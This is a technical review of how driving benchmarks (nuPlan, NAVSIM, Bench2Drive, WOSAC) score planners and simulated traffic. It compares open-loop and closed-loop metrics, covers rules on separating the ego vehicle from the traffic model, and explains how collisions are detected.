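Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. $\rho$ is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *Pearson's correlation*, $r$, uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they fit a straight line.

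Codevilla and colleagues made an early comparison of open-loop and closed-loop scores in 2018, using vision-based driving models in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated streets. Dauner and colleagues cite it as evidence that open-loop results can have little correlation with closed-loop driving. In their own 2023 experiments on nuPlan, they found a negative correlation.

### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

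Dauner and colleagues built one planner for each kind of test. PDM-Open is a small neural network trained to minimise distance from the human driver's path over eight seconds. Its only inputs are the next 120 metres of the route's centre line and the ego vehicle's last two seconds of motion, so it has no information about other road users.

PDM-Closed has no learned parts. It generates 15 candidate paths by running IDM at five target speeds and three sideways offsets, and simulates each for four seconds. It then chooses the path that scores highest on a function closely resembling nuPlan's closed-loop score.

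They compared these planners with four others on Val14, and added a hybrid of the two:

| Planner | Type | OLS | CLS-NR | CLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Both | 84 | 93 | 92 |

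PDM-Open has the best open-loop score although it ignores all traffic. IDM has the worst, but it drives better in closed-loop simulation than every learned planner. In one scenario, IDM chooses a different lane from the human and stays on the road. PDM-Open predicts the human's lane correctly, but its errors accumulate until the car leaves the road.

Changes to a single planner often moved the two scores in opposite directions too:

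| Change | OLS | CLS-NR | CLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM: cut maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s² | 38 → 48 | 76 → 66 | 77 → 54 |
| PDM-Open without centre line: add past motion | 69 → 72 | 50 → 34 | 51 → 38 |
| PDM-Open with centre line: add past motion | 85 → 86 | 53 → 50 | 54 → 54 |
| PDM-Open without past motion: add centre line | 69 → 85 | 50 → 53 | 51 → 54 |
| GC-PGP: average its predicted paths | 83 → 84 | 59 → 50 | 55 → 49 |

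With an acceleration limit of 0.1 m/s², a car that starts from a standstill covers at most 11 metres in a 15-second scenario. If the human driver covered more than 56 metres, nuPlan gives the car a score of zero for lack of progress. The limit probably raises OLS because it keeps the planned speed close to the current speed, which is often a good guess for the next few seconds.

The harm from past motion is consistent with the extrapolation problem, in which a model continues its recent movement. Dauner and colleagues report the GC-PGP result in their supplement. It comes from replacing the highest-ranked group of predicted paths with the mean of all predicted paths. As in the merge example, this mean can run between two sensible manoeuvres.

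### Is the negative correlation general?

Among the six planners in the table other than the hybrid, the rank correlation between OLS and CLS-R is −0.77. Adding the hybrid weakens it to −0.36, so the correlation depends heavily on which planners are included.

Much of the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop scores comes from the contrast between learned and rule-based planners. Learned planners do well in open loop because they imitate the human's path, while PDM-Closed does well in closed loop because it directly optimises something close to the closed-loop score. Within the rule-based group, PDM-Closed beats IDM on both scores. Giving PDM-Open the centre line also improves both, because knowing where the road goes helps with prediction and with driving. Replaying the human's own trajectory gives a perfect OLS and a CLS-NR of 94.

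The length of the open-loop comparison matters as well. In PDM-Hybrid, a version of the 2023 challenge winner, Dauner and colleagues varied the point at which the neural network starts to correct PDM-Closed's plan:

| Corrections begin after | OLS | CLS-R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s (whole plan) | 87 | 58 |
| 2 s | 84 | 92 |
| 2.5 s | 84 | 92 |
| 3 s | 72 | 92 |
| Never (PDM-Closed) | 42 | 92 |

Correcting only the part of the plan after two seconds doubles the open-loop score (OLS) and leaves the driving unchanged. Correcting the first two seconds as well adds just 3 points to OLS but lowers the closed-loop score by 34 points. An eight-second OLS therefore depends mostly on the part of the plan after two seconds, even though only the first two seconds affect the driving.

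*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 rule-based and 46 learned planners on nuPlan, a larger sample than in the 2023 study, and found almost no correlation between the closed-loop score and either ADE or OLS. The negative correlation in the 2023 study seems to be specific to its planners and its eight-second score. In both studies, distance from the human driver's path was a poor guide to which planner drives best.

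### Open-loop scores that check for collisions

Distance errors are especially uninformative on easy scenes. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) examined models for the nuScenes dataset, including Ego-MLP, a small network that receives the ego vehicle's state but no camera images. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports that such "blind" models reached state-of-the-art displacement errors. One reason it gives is that about 75% of nuScenes scenarios are simple straight driving, where continuing the current motion is nearly always right.

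NAVSIM's designers therefore changed both the scenes and the score. They removed scenes in which a car that simply kept its speed and heading would do well, along with scenes in which the human scored badly, often because of labelling errors. The score, PDMS, checks the simulated four-second plan much as nuPlan checks a closed-loop drive:

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

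NC is the score for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. NAVSIM measures progress against the distance PDM-Closed could have safely covered, so unlike nuPlan, it doesn't compare the planner with the human driver.

On the filtered scenes, a blind model scored 65.6 and models with cameras scored between 83 and 84. Without the filter, simply driving at constant velocity scored 79, and the human driver scored only 91.

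To test whether PDMS predicts closed-loop results, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) ran 151 planners on 396 nuPlan scenarios. The planners, listed in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, were 10 constant-speed or constant-acceleration baselines, 15 versions of IDM, 12 of PDM-Closed, 24 of Urban Driver and 90 of PlanCNN. The researchers computed OLS and PDMS from the first plan in each scenario and compared both with the closed-loop score for the full 15 seconds.

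PDMS agreed with the closed-loop score better than OLS did, in both rank and linear correlation. This was also true within each of the five types of planner, where PDMS always had a positive correlation. The researchers then varied the tests:

- **Shorter drives.** Cutting the closed-loop drive from 15 to 4 seconds raised the correlation for both open-loop scores.
- **Slower replanning.** Replanning at 2 Hz instead of 10 Hz also raised it, which is what one would expect if compounding errors cause part of the disagreement.
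- **Longer plans.** PDMS agreed better with the closed-loop score when it covered more of the plan, from 2 up to 8 seconds.
- **Reactive traffic.** Replacing log replay with IDM traffic made little difference.

Some of this agreement arises because PDMS is a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop score and uses many of the same terms. The 151 planners are variants of a few designs, and more than half are versions of one network, so they provide less independent evidence than 151 unrelated planners would.

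Cao and colleagues put numbers on a later version of the score. With a single plan per scene, its correlation with an eight-second closed-loop score was $r$ = 0.83. They raised this to 0.89 with a method they call *pseudo-simulation*:

1. The planner makes a four-second plan from a recorded scene, and the evaluator simulates and scores it.
2. The planner makes further plans from about 12 artificial scenes, prepared in advance, in which the car is somewhere near the human's position four seconds later.
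3. The evaluator scores these plans too, and gives the most weight to those whose starting point is closest to where the first plan ended.
4. The final score is the first score times this weighted average.

The artificial scenes test whether a planner can handle states the human driver never reached, without running a simulator step by step. A camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions. It scored 44.2 from the displaced positions, so most of the drop comes from the displacement rather than image quality. The method needs about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for the closed-loop drive.

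Even at $r$ = 0.89, a linear fit to the scores leaves about a fifth of the variation between planners unexplained. Guan and colleagues therefore treat NAVSIM-style scores as proxy evidence and recommend reporting a reactive closed-loop test alongside them.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

The nuPlan studies used closely related scores on the same kind of data. Predicting results in a different simulator is a harder test for an open-loop score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for driving models on NAVSIM, which uses real images, and on Bench2Drive, which runs 220 short routes in CARLA with reactive traffic. Bench2Drive's Driving Score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

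Of the 15 methods they considered, 8 had complete results on both:

| Method | PDMS | Progress (EP) | Driving Score | Rank by PDMS | Rank by Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 1 | 2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 2 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 3 | 5 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 5 | 4 |
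| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 7 | 7 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 8 | 8 |

The rank correlation is 0.90 ($p$ = 0.002), and the two scores order only 3 of the 28 possible pairs of methods differently. With only eight methods, the correlation is very uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the weaker methods. Among the five with the highest PDMS, the rank correlation is 0.6, and the method with the highest PDMS is not the best driver.

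Wang and colleagues compared displacement error with a stricter version of the Driving Score across seven methods. UniAD had the lowest error (0.73 metres) but the second-worst Driving Score (37.7). Hydra-NeXt had the best Driving Score (65.9), with an error of 0.92 metres. The paper reports a correlation of −0.36 between error and Driving Score, but the values in its table give −0.14. A negative correlation is desirable because it means that lower errors go with better driving. With only seven methods, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, and leaving out TCP, the worst on both measures, turns the correlation positive (0.37).

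SafeDrive accounts for two of the three reversed pairs. Of the eight methods, it scores best on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but it comes fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute its closed-loop rank to excessive caution, because Bench2Drive can multiply the Driving Score by 0.7 when a car drives too slowly.

Their data support this only weakly. They say the scoring protocol for these eight methods reports slow driving separately and doesn't deduct it from the Driving Score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two methods that overtook it on Driving Score. Chance may have contributed, because the same model's Driving Score varies by about 5 points between runs and SafeDrive finished 7 and 9 points behind those two.

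Wang and colleagues also correlated each part of PDMS with the Driving Score. Progress (EP) had the highest correlation, at 0.83, followed by drivable area (DAC) at 0.71, time to collision at 0.59 and collisions (NC) at 0.45. All eight methods score between 97.8 and 99.5 for collisions, which is too little variation to conclude that avoiding collisions matters less. The simplified scores NC × DAC × EP and DAC × EP both have the same rank correlation with the Driving Score as the full PDMS, but eight methods are too few to distinguish these formulas.

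Closed-loop testing can also show differences between planners that a single score hides. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, two planners had Driving Scores only 0.02 apart in CARLA, but one got further along the route by driving more aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions. Open-loop log replay can't show this trade-off because the log fixes how far the car gets.

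The eight methods differ in their sensors, network designs and training data, any of which could affect both scores, so comparisons within one design may give different results. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Waymo report in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a power law as researchers scaled up one family of models, but the relationship did not hold across designs. That would make open-loop loss more useful for deciding how far to scale a model than for choosing between two unrelated ones. Smaller design changes can still make the two measures disagree, as with the *Lao Siji* variant that had the lowest displacement error in its group but the most additional failures.

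### Do better forecasts make a planner drive better?

The studies so far compare an ego vehicle's plan with its own driving, whereas the models in forecasting benchmarks predict *other* road users. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a planner drives better when it receives more accurate predictions.

The experiment ran each of eight predictors with each of two planners in 50 nuPlan scenes, each 15 seconds long. The scenes were chosen because the ego vehicle and another road user would have reached the same point within three seconds of each other. The other road users followed their recorded movements from the log.

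The simpler planner, MPCC, plans around only the most probable predicted path of each road user. RBMPCC, a *contingency planner*, prepares several plans for different predicted futures. The plans begin with the same actions, so the car can see what other road users do before committing to one.

Three of the predictors are neural networks with published designs, and three more are smaller versions of them. The kinematic predictor only extrapolates current motion, and the oracle returns the recorded future motion.

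| Predictor | Parameters (millions) | minADE in simulation (m) | Score, MPCC | Score, RBMPCC | Collisions, MPCC | Collisions, RBMPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | – | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 0.87 | 0.654 | 0.837 | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 | 0.88 | 0.693 | 0.836 | 10% | 4% |
| MTR | 65.2 | 0.94 | 0.697 | 0.818 | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 0.98 | 0.697 | 0.850 | 16% | 2% |
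| Autobot | 1.5 | 1.07 | 0.585 | 0.790 | 14% | 8% |
| Autobot-Mini | 0.74 | 1.18 | 0.580 | 0.805 | 14% | 4% |
| Kinematic | – | 1.52 or 2.93 | 0.697 | 0.748 | 18% | 4% |

(The kinematic predictor's minADE is 1.52 metres with six guesses and 2.93 with one.)

RBMPCC generally drives better with more accurate predictors. Across all eight predictors, the rank correlation between accuracy and nuPlan's closed-loop score is 0.83, with the oracle first and the kinematic predictor last. For the six neural networks alone, the correlation is 0.6, and MTR-Mini, the best of them in simulation, is only fourth in accuracy. Bouzidi and colleagues found that RBMPCC's driving stayed robust until minADE reached about 1.3 metres.

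By comparison, they note that only 8 centimetres separate the top 20 entries on Waymo's forecasting leaderboard. If the pattern holds elsewhere, differences that small have little to do with how a car drives.

For MPCC, the correlation over all eight predictors is only 0.37. The kinematic predictor does as well as MTR and better than both versions of Wayformer, despite its much larger errors. One likely reason is that its predictions are steady. Bouzidi and colleagues measured how far the predicted position for a given future moment shifts between time steps, relative to the road user's speed. Autobot's shifts were about five times the kinematic predictor's, and Autobot scored far worse with MPCC. If the most probable prediction for an oncoming car switches between yielding and going ahead, a planner that relies on it must keep changing its plan. Forecasting benchmarks don't measure this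 because they evaluate only one prediction per scene.

The choice of planner affected the score more than the choice of predictor did. RBMPCC with the kinematic predictor scored 0.748, slightly higher than MPCC with perfect knowledge of the future.

Bouzidi and colleagues also conclude that smaller networks can drive as well as larger ones, and write that MTR-Mini consistently outperforms MTR. In their table, it does so only with RBMPCC. With MPCC, the two have equal scores and MTR-Mini collides more often. The experiment used 50 scenes, so even the difference between collision rates of 8% and 2% comes from three scenes. The traffic was replayed, so the experiment can't show whether a predictor anticipates how other vehicles would respond to a merge.

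### Distance and realism in WOSAC

The 2023 WOSAC results allow a related comparison for simulated traffic. The distance errors and the realism score both come from the same 32 closed-loop rollouts, so the comparison tests whether distance from the log is a good substitute for realism. It does not measure the effect of open-loop testing.

Montali and colleagues observe that entries with a lower minADE tend to have higher realism scores, and that ADE shows no such trend. Rank correlations computed from their results, leaving out the logged oracle, add a qualification:

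| Entries | minADE and realism | ADE and realism |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| The 6 most realistic | 0.77 | −0.03 |

(Positive values mean that lower errors go with higher realism.)

Over all 12 entries, ADE agrees fairly well with the realism score, because the weakest baselines, such as random positions and constant velocity, score badly on every metric. Among the six best entries, ADE does not help predict which traffic is more realistic. minADE still does, probably because both minADE and the realism score improve when a model's rollouts are varied enough to include one similar to the recorded future.

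Individual rankings still differ near the top:

| Entry | Realism | minADE (m) | ADE (m) | Acceleration likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTE | 0.645 | 1.674 | 3.859 | 0.222 |
| MVTA | 0.636 | 1.866 | 3.925 | 0.220 |
| MTR+++ | 0.608 | 1.679 | 2.125 | 0.107 |

MTR+++ has by far the lowest ADE of the three, and its minADE is 19 centimetres lower than MVTA's and almost equal to MVTE's, but its traffic is the least realistic. Its likelihoods for collisions and road departures are close to MVTA's, and linear acceleration accounts for over a third of the gap in realism between MTR+++ and MVTA. MTR+++ replans only every two seconds, which may cause unnatural changes in speed when a new plan begins. Such brief changes barely alter a car's position, so they have almost no effect on ADE or minADE.

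## How do assumptions about the ego vehicle change the result?

Every closed-loop simulation needs something to drive the ego vehicle, and how this is done affects the scores in both nuPlan and WOSAC. In nuPlan, the planner under test drives it, together with a fixed controller and vehicle model. WOSAC tests the traffic, but each entrant also supplies the model that drives the ego vehicle.

### WOSAC's separation rule

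WOSAC's rule that the ego vehicle and the other road users need separate models also limits each model to past states. Waymo writes the rule as a product over the $T$ steps of a rollout. In slightly simplified notation:

$$p(S^{\text{ego}}_{1:T},S^{\text{world}}_{1:T}\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(S^{\text{ego}}_t\mid s_{<t},c)\;p(S^{\text{world}}_t\mid s_{<t},c)$$

Here $S^{\text{ego}}_t$ is the ego vehicle's position at step $t$, $S^{\text{world}}_t$ is the position of every other agent, $s_{<t}$ is all positions before that step, and $c$ is the starting information, such as the map. $\pi$ is the model of the ego vehicle, and the second factor is the model of the world.

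The product means that the two models sample their next moves independently, given the past. If either the ego vehicle or the truck could go first at the merge, a single joint model could produce rollouts in which the ego vehicle goes first half the time and the truck the other half, without any conflict. With two separate models that each sample "go" or "wait" with equal probability, both vehicles would go in a quarter of cases and both would wait in another quarter. The vehicles then have to resolve the conflict as drivers do, by responding to each other's movements over the following steps.

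The WOSAC rule separates only the ego vehicle from other road users, so an entrant may still use one joint model for all the other traffic. The ego model and the traffic model may also be copies of one network. The Wayformer baseline drives every road user with the same network, and Montali and colleagues count it as properly separated.

A valid entry must run the rollout in closed loop as well as use separate models. The WOSAC paper's invalid algorithm has a separate model for every road user, but each model returns all eight seconds of motion at once. If a new ego model brakes after three seconds, the truck can't respond, whereas in a valid rollout it can begin to respond at the next step.

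These requirements matter when a developer replaces $\pi$ with a new planner and leaves the traffic model unchanged. If the traffic behaves well only with the ego model it came with, its reactions to the new planner don't reliably show whether that planner is safe.

### Entries that broke the rules

According to the 2023 paper, entries that break either requirement don't count on the leaderboard, and the organisers judge this from each team's report. Three outside entries in the paper's own results table broke at least one of them:

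| Entry | New plan at every step | Separate ego model | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTA | Yes | Yes | 0.636 |
| MTR+++ | No, every 2 s | No | 0.608 |
| Joint-Multipath++ | No, one plan for 8 s | No | 0.533 |
| CAD | No, one plan for 8 s | Yes | 0.531 |

(Joint-Multipath++ arrived after the competition had closed.)

CAD met the separation requirement by using two saved versions of one forecasting network, one for the ego vehicle and one for the other scored road users. But it generated whole futures at once and, if one contained a collision, discarded it and tried again, up to a maximum number of attempts. Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove collisions the ego vehicle caused, which would make a careless planner look safer than it is.

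Even if the organisers ran the entrants' code on Waymo's servers, a program could break the rules by computing all eight seconds at the first call, storing them, and returning them one step at a time. To prevent this, the organisers would have to forbid programs from storing any data between calls, so that each output depended only on the inputs they had just sent.

### Traffic that meets an unfamiliar ego vehicle

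Montali and colleagues propose testing each traffic model with held-out ego planners that the entrant doesn't control, which would be a more direct check. WOSAC has not adopted this. Waymo's current rules still have entrants simulate the ego vehicle, and the evaluator scores how closely it imitates recorded driving, as it does for other road users. An ego model that drives more cautiously than the recorded car can therefore lower the score. If a scene scores badly, the total doesn't show whether the ego model or the traffic caused the low score.

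*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) later reported similar tests outside the challenge, in which the ego vehicle replayed its log while a traffic model controlled all other agents. In one scene, the ego vehicle stopped at an intersection as the light turned yellow, as it had in the log, and the simulated car behind failed to react and hit it. If the model had also controlled the ego vehicle, it would have driven it through the intersection.

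The study compared realism scores for 4,393 WOMD scenes with and without the replayed ego vehicle. A simulation counts as "confused" if replay lowers its score by more than 0.05, with or without the ego vehicle included in the scoring.

| Model | Realism | Confused scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP has a higher realism score than TrafficBots, but its confusion rate under replay is twice as high. Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's robustness to its open-loop training, during which the model never controls the other road users. TrafficBots and GUMP learn from rollouts in which they control every road user. When the researchers retrained TrafficBots with each road user having a 10% chance of following its log, the model's confusion rate fell to 7.2% and its realism score hardly changed, at 0.655.

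Replaying the human driver's logged trajectory for the ego vehicle is an easy case, because the surrounding drivers were responding to that same behavior when the log was recorded. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, used ego trajectories that differ from the log. They took candidate trajectories from a learned planner on nuPlan scenes, kept those that a car could drive but that conflicted with the recorded traffic, and checked by hand that the other road users could reasonably avoid a collision. The resulting 2,636 scenes include different turns, lane changes and speed changes. If the other road users replay their logs, at least one collides with the ego vehicle in 83% of scenes.

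The next table gives the number of road users per 100 scenes that collide with the ego vehicle and are at fault. In the first test the traffic model also drives the ego vehicle, and in the second the ego vehicle follows the new trajectory.

| Model | ADE (m) | Model drives ego vehicle | Ego vehicle follows new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 1.94 | 25.3 | 62.0 |
| VBD | 1.16 | 8.2 | 22.8 |
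| MTR | 2.55 | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| SMART | 0.80 | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| CAT-K | 0.80 | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 | 1.0 | 14.1 |
| Log replay | – | – | 98.3 |

(CTG and VBD are diffusion models, which generate motion by gradually removing random noise. The ADE comes from the first test.)

All the models do much better than log replay, so they do react. But for SMART, CAT-K and TrajTok, collisions are 11 to 15 times as frequent when the model no longer drives the ego vehicle. A model that drives every agent can rely on the ego vehicle to behave as the model predicts. WOSAC's separation rule doesn't fully remove this advantage, because two copies of one network will tend to predict each other well even if each uses only the past.

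The increase probably exaggerates the problem for normal use. Zhang and colleagues selected the new trajectories because they cause conflicts, so the second test is harder for any traffic model. The ego vehicle also follows its trajectory even when a competent planner would brake.

The test still reveals differences that closeness to the log doesn't. CTG stays closer to the log than MTR but has four times as many collisions with the independent ego vehicle. The researchers also note that CAT-K is more realistic than SMART but reacts slightly worse, though the difference in reactions is only about two collisions in the test set, too few to mean much.

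The best replan rate also depends on what controls the ego vehicle. In the Wayformer experiment on WOSAC, frequent replanning made the simulation less realistic because errors accumulated. In ReactSim-Bench, replanning more than once a second generally reduced collisions because the traffic model received the ego vehicle's latest movements sooner. For some models, accumulating errors outweighed this benefit at the highest rates.

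Pourkeshavarz and colleagues came closer to the original proposal by having independent planners, which can respond to the traffic, drive the ego vehicle on nuPlan. In AutoWorld's traffic, the ego vehicle's collision rate was 10.5% with a rule-based planner and 13.1% with a learned one. In traffic from Nexus, an earlier diffusion model, the rates were 34.5% and 38.3%. Both traffic models were tested with the same planners, so the comparison between them is fair, but the rates include the planners' own mistakes. The researchers also chose the planners themselves, whereas a held-out test would hide the planners from entrants.

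### Which road users count

WOSAC's realism score covers only some of the simulated road users. Wang and colleagues, who developed CRAFT, explain that the selection favours those that the sensors tracked for long enough to measure reliably. Developers can therefore neglect the others. CAD, for example, moved all unscored road users at constant velocity.

Some unscored road users strongly influence how the ego vehicle drives. Schofield and colleagues used existing labels to identify the road users that had influenced the recorded ego vehicle's driving, and added those road users to the scored set. The share of scenes in which replay confused TrafficBots rose from 16.7% to 24.8%. To test a planner, a developer needs realistic behavior from these road users more than from a well-tracked car on the far side of the intersection.

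The choice of road users also changes how large an improvement looks. When Wang and colleagues applied CRAFT to CAT-K, the collision rate from WOSAC's evaluator fell by 17%. They also measured the share of scenes in which at least one moving road user collided, and it fell by 31%, from 15.7% to 10.8%.

nuPlan scores only the ego vehicle. If the planner cuts in and the car behind brakes so hard that a third car hits it, the planner loses no points for that collision.

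### Why the human driver doesn't score 100 on nuPlan

Dauner and colleagues tested a planner that returns the human driver's recorded trajectory. On Val14, it scored 94 in non-reactive traffic and 80 in reactive traffic.

They attribute the imperfect closed-loop scores partly to nuPlan's controller, which occasionally drifts from the trajectory it receives. The simulated car therefore doesn't drive exactly where the human drove. Their supplement gives the average of each term in non-reactive traffic:

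| Term | Average for the replayed human |
|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 99 |
| Drivable area | 98 |
| Driving direction | 99 |
| Making progress | 100 |
| Time to collision | 94 |
| Progress | 99 |
| Speed limit | 97 |
| Comfort | 99 |

With nuPlan's weights, the last four terms account for about 3 of the 6 missing points, and the multipliers account for the rest. Drift could explain why the car sometimes leaves the drivable area, since a corner only has to be 0.3 metres outside to count. Drift is unlikely to explain most of the speeding, because the human drivers often exceeded the limit themselves.

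Drift can't explain the further loss of 14 points in reactive traffic. The replayed trajectory doesn't depend on the other vehicles, and the controller is the same, so the ego vehicle should drive the same path in both modes, with the same speed, comfort and progress. Only collisions and time to collision can then differ. To lose 14 points, the ego vehicle would need new at-fault collisions in about 15% of scenarios, a low time to collision in about 45%, or a mix of the two.

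The likely reason is that the IDM vehicles move differently from the recorded ones, while the replayed human can't respond. Suppose the ego vehicle waits at a red light, 5 metres behind another car. In the log, the car in front pulls away at 2 m/s² and the human follows one second later with the same acceleration, so the gap grows. If the IDM version of the front car accelerates at only 1 m/s², the replayed ego vehicle hits it after about 5.5 seconds, and the evaluator counts the collision as the ego vehicle's fault.

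IDM vehicles can also fail to make room for the ego vehicle. *nuPlan-R* reports that they collide with it more often than learned vehicles do, because they respond only to the vehicle directly ahead. If the human driver merged into a gap that another driver had opened, that gap may not exist in the reactive simulation.

A real driver would have adapted to the reactive traffic, so the score of 80 doesn't measure how well people drive in it. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scores 92 in this mode, but that doesn't show that it drives better than the human.

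### A planner that rehearses the test

PDM-Closed compensates for the controller by simulating its candidate paths before choosing one. According to the supplement, it runs each of its 15 candidates through a faster copy of nuPlan's controller and vehicle model, with the same parameters. If the simulation shows the controller cutting a corner and putting a wheel off the road, the planner can choose another path.

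It then scores the simulated paths much as nuPlan will score the drive:

- **Multipliers:** It checks at-fault collisions, the drivable area and driving direction. It leaves out nuPlan's minimum-progress rule, which requires the distance the human covered.
- **Weighted terms:** It uses time to collision, progress and comfort with nuPlan's own weights. It leaves out the speed limit because all its candidates already respect it.
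- **Progress:** It compares each candidate with the one that gets furthest without breaking any of the multiplier rules.

The planner can't copy the future movement of other road users, so it assumes that they keep their current speed and direction. It brakes hard if even the best candidate would lead to a collision within two seconds.

Dauner and colleagues say their hybrid planner, which drives the same way, matches or beats the replayed human because of this rehearsal. This is plausible in non-reactive traffic, where the planner scores 93 and the replayed human 94. In reactive traffic, most of the planner's 12-point lead probably comes from its ability to react to other vehicles, which the replayed human lacks.

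PDM-Closed's CLS-R fell from 92 to 89 without the sideways offsets, 88 without the different target speeds and 86 without the forecast of other road users. These tests keep the controller and scoring rules copied from the benchmark, so they don't show how much of the gain over plain IDM, which scores 77, comes from that copying.

Predicting how a car will respond to commands is standard engineering in real planners too. But the planner's vehicle model matches the car almost perfectly in nuPlan, and never exactly on real roads. Real roads also have no equivalent of nuPlan's published scoring formula. A planner that uses knowledge of nuPlan's vehicle model and scoring formula may therefore lose more performance outside nuPlan than one that doesn't.

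### What the ego vehicle knows about its route

A nuPlan planner receives a goal position and a list of the road sections that lead to it. Both come from the recorded drive, so they show which way the human driver turned at each intersection. The planner still has to choose its lane, speed and timing. Dauner and colleagues gave PDM-Open the centre line of its route and found that route information helps prediction more than driving.

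WOSAC entrants receive no goal or route for any road user. Montali and colleagues point out that drivers' goals are not observable and are hard to extract reliably from recordings. At an intersection, the ego model has to infer from about one second of motion whether the car will turn, and should spread its 32 rollouts over the plausible choices. A planner in a real automated vehicle knows its destination, so it may approach an intersection differently from the ego model that an entrant used to test the traffic.

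nuPlan's planners also have a limitation that a real car doesn't have. They receive only the road users that the recording vehicle's sensors detected at that moment. If the simulated car gets ahead of the human, another vehicle can suddenly appear right in front of it, because the recording vehicle had not yet come close enough to detect it. Dauner and colleagues report that this can cause collisions that the planner had no chance to avoid.

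## What counts as a collision, and how much does it matter?

A collision in these benchmarks is an overlap between two shapes on a map. The shapes only approximate the vehicles, and the simulation doesn't model the physical effects of contact. Each benchmark therefore needs a rule for what counts as contact, and nuPlan also needs one for who caused it. These rules matter because one at-fault collision can reduce a nuPlan scenario's score to zero, and collisions and road departures make up half of WOSAC's score.

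### Boxes and capsules

Logs describe every road user as a rectangular box. To detect collisions, WOSAC's evaluator computes the *signed distance* between two boxes, which is the gap in metres if they are apart and a negative number if they overlap. Montali and colleagues compute it using the *Minkowski difference*, the polygon formed by subtracting every point of one box from every point of the other. This polygon contains the point (0, 0) exactly when the boxes share a point, and the distance from (0, 0) to its edge is the size of the gap or overlap. A road user has collided if its signed distance to the nearest object falls below zero at any step.

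The evaluator represents cars as boxes with square corners, although real cars have rounded ones. Suppose the ego vehicle merges behind another car, and its front left corner passes close to that car's rear right corner. At their closest, the two boxes overlap by 10 cm in both directions, so the evaluator records a collision. If the real cars' corners have a radius of 30 cm, the cars are still 11 cm apart.

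In March 2024, Waymo replaced the boxes in its collision check with *capsules*, rectangles with rounded ends, because capsules are closer to the shapes of real vehicles. If both cars in the example are 2 metres wide and their capsules end in full semicircles, the capsules are 69 cm apart. This removes the false contact, but it can also hide a real one, since two trucks with square corners would have hit each other in the same position.

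Road departures have a similar problem, because the evaluator measures from the box's corners to the road edge. The 2024 update also fixed some errors at overpasses, where the edges of one road cross the surface of another on a flat map. Waymo left the older leaderboards unchanged, so a collision likelihood from 2023 isn't comparable with a current one.

Small position errors are enough to cause collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* replayed about 10,000 logged drives of the recording car in a simulator. With exact movements, the car had no collisions and left the road in 0.8% of drives. When the researchers rounded each movement to a grid, which displaced the car by 10 cm on average, it collided in 0.4% of drives and left the road in 1.2%.

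### The December 2023 correction

A bug in the validity check for collisions and off-road driving affected WOSAC's first collision scores. Waymo (2023) fixed it in December of that year, according to its release notes. A time step is valid for a road user if the log has a usable measurement of that road user at that moment. Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* leaderboard keeps the results from before 5 December, and the official results of the 2023 competition are still based on them.

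Montali and colleagues published realism scores from before and after the correction:

| Entry | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| MVTE | 0.517 | 0.645 |
| MVTA | 0.509 | 0.636 |
| Joint-Multipath++ | 0.489 | 0.533 |
| MTR+++ | 0.470 | 0.608 |
| CAD | 0.432 | 0.531 |
| Wayformer, identical rollouts, 2 Hz | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| Wayformer, identical rollouts, 10 Hz | 0.291 | 0.338 |
| Logged oracle | 0.765 | 0.722 |

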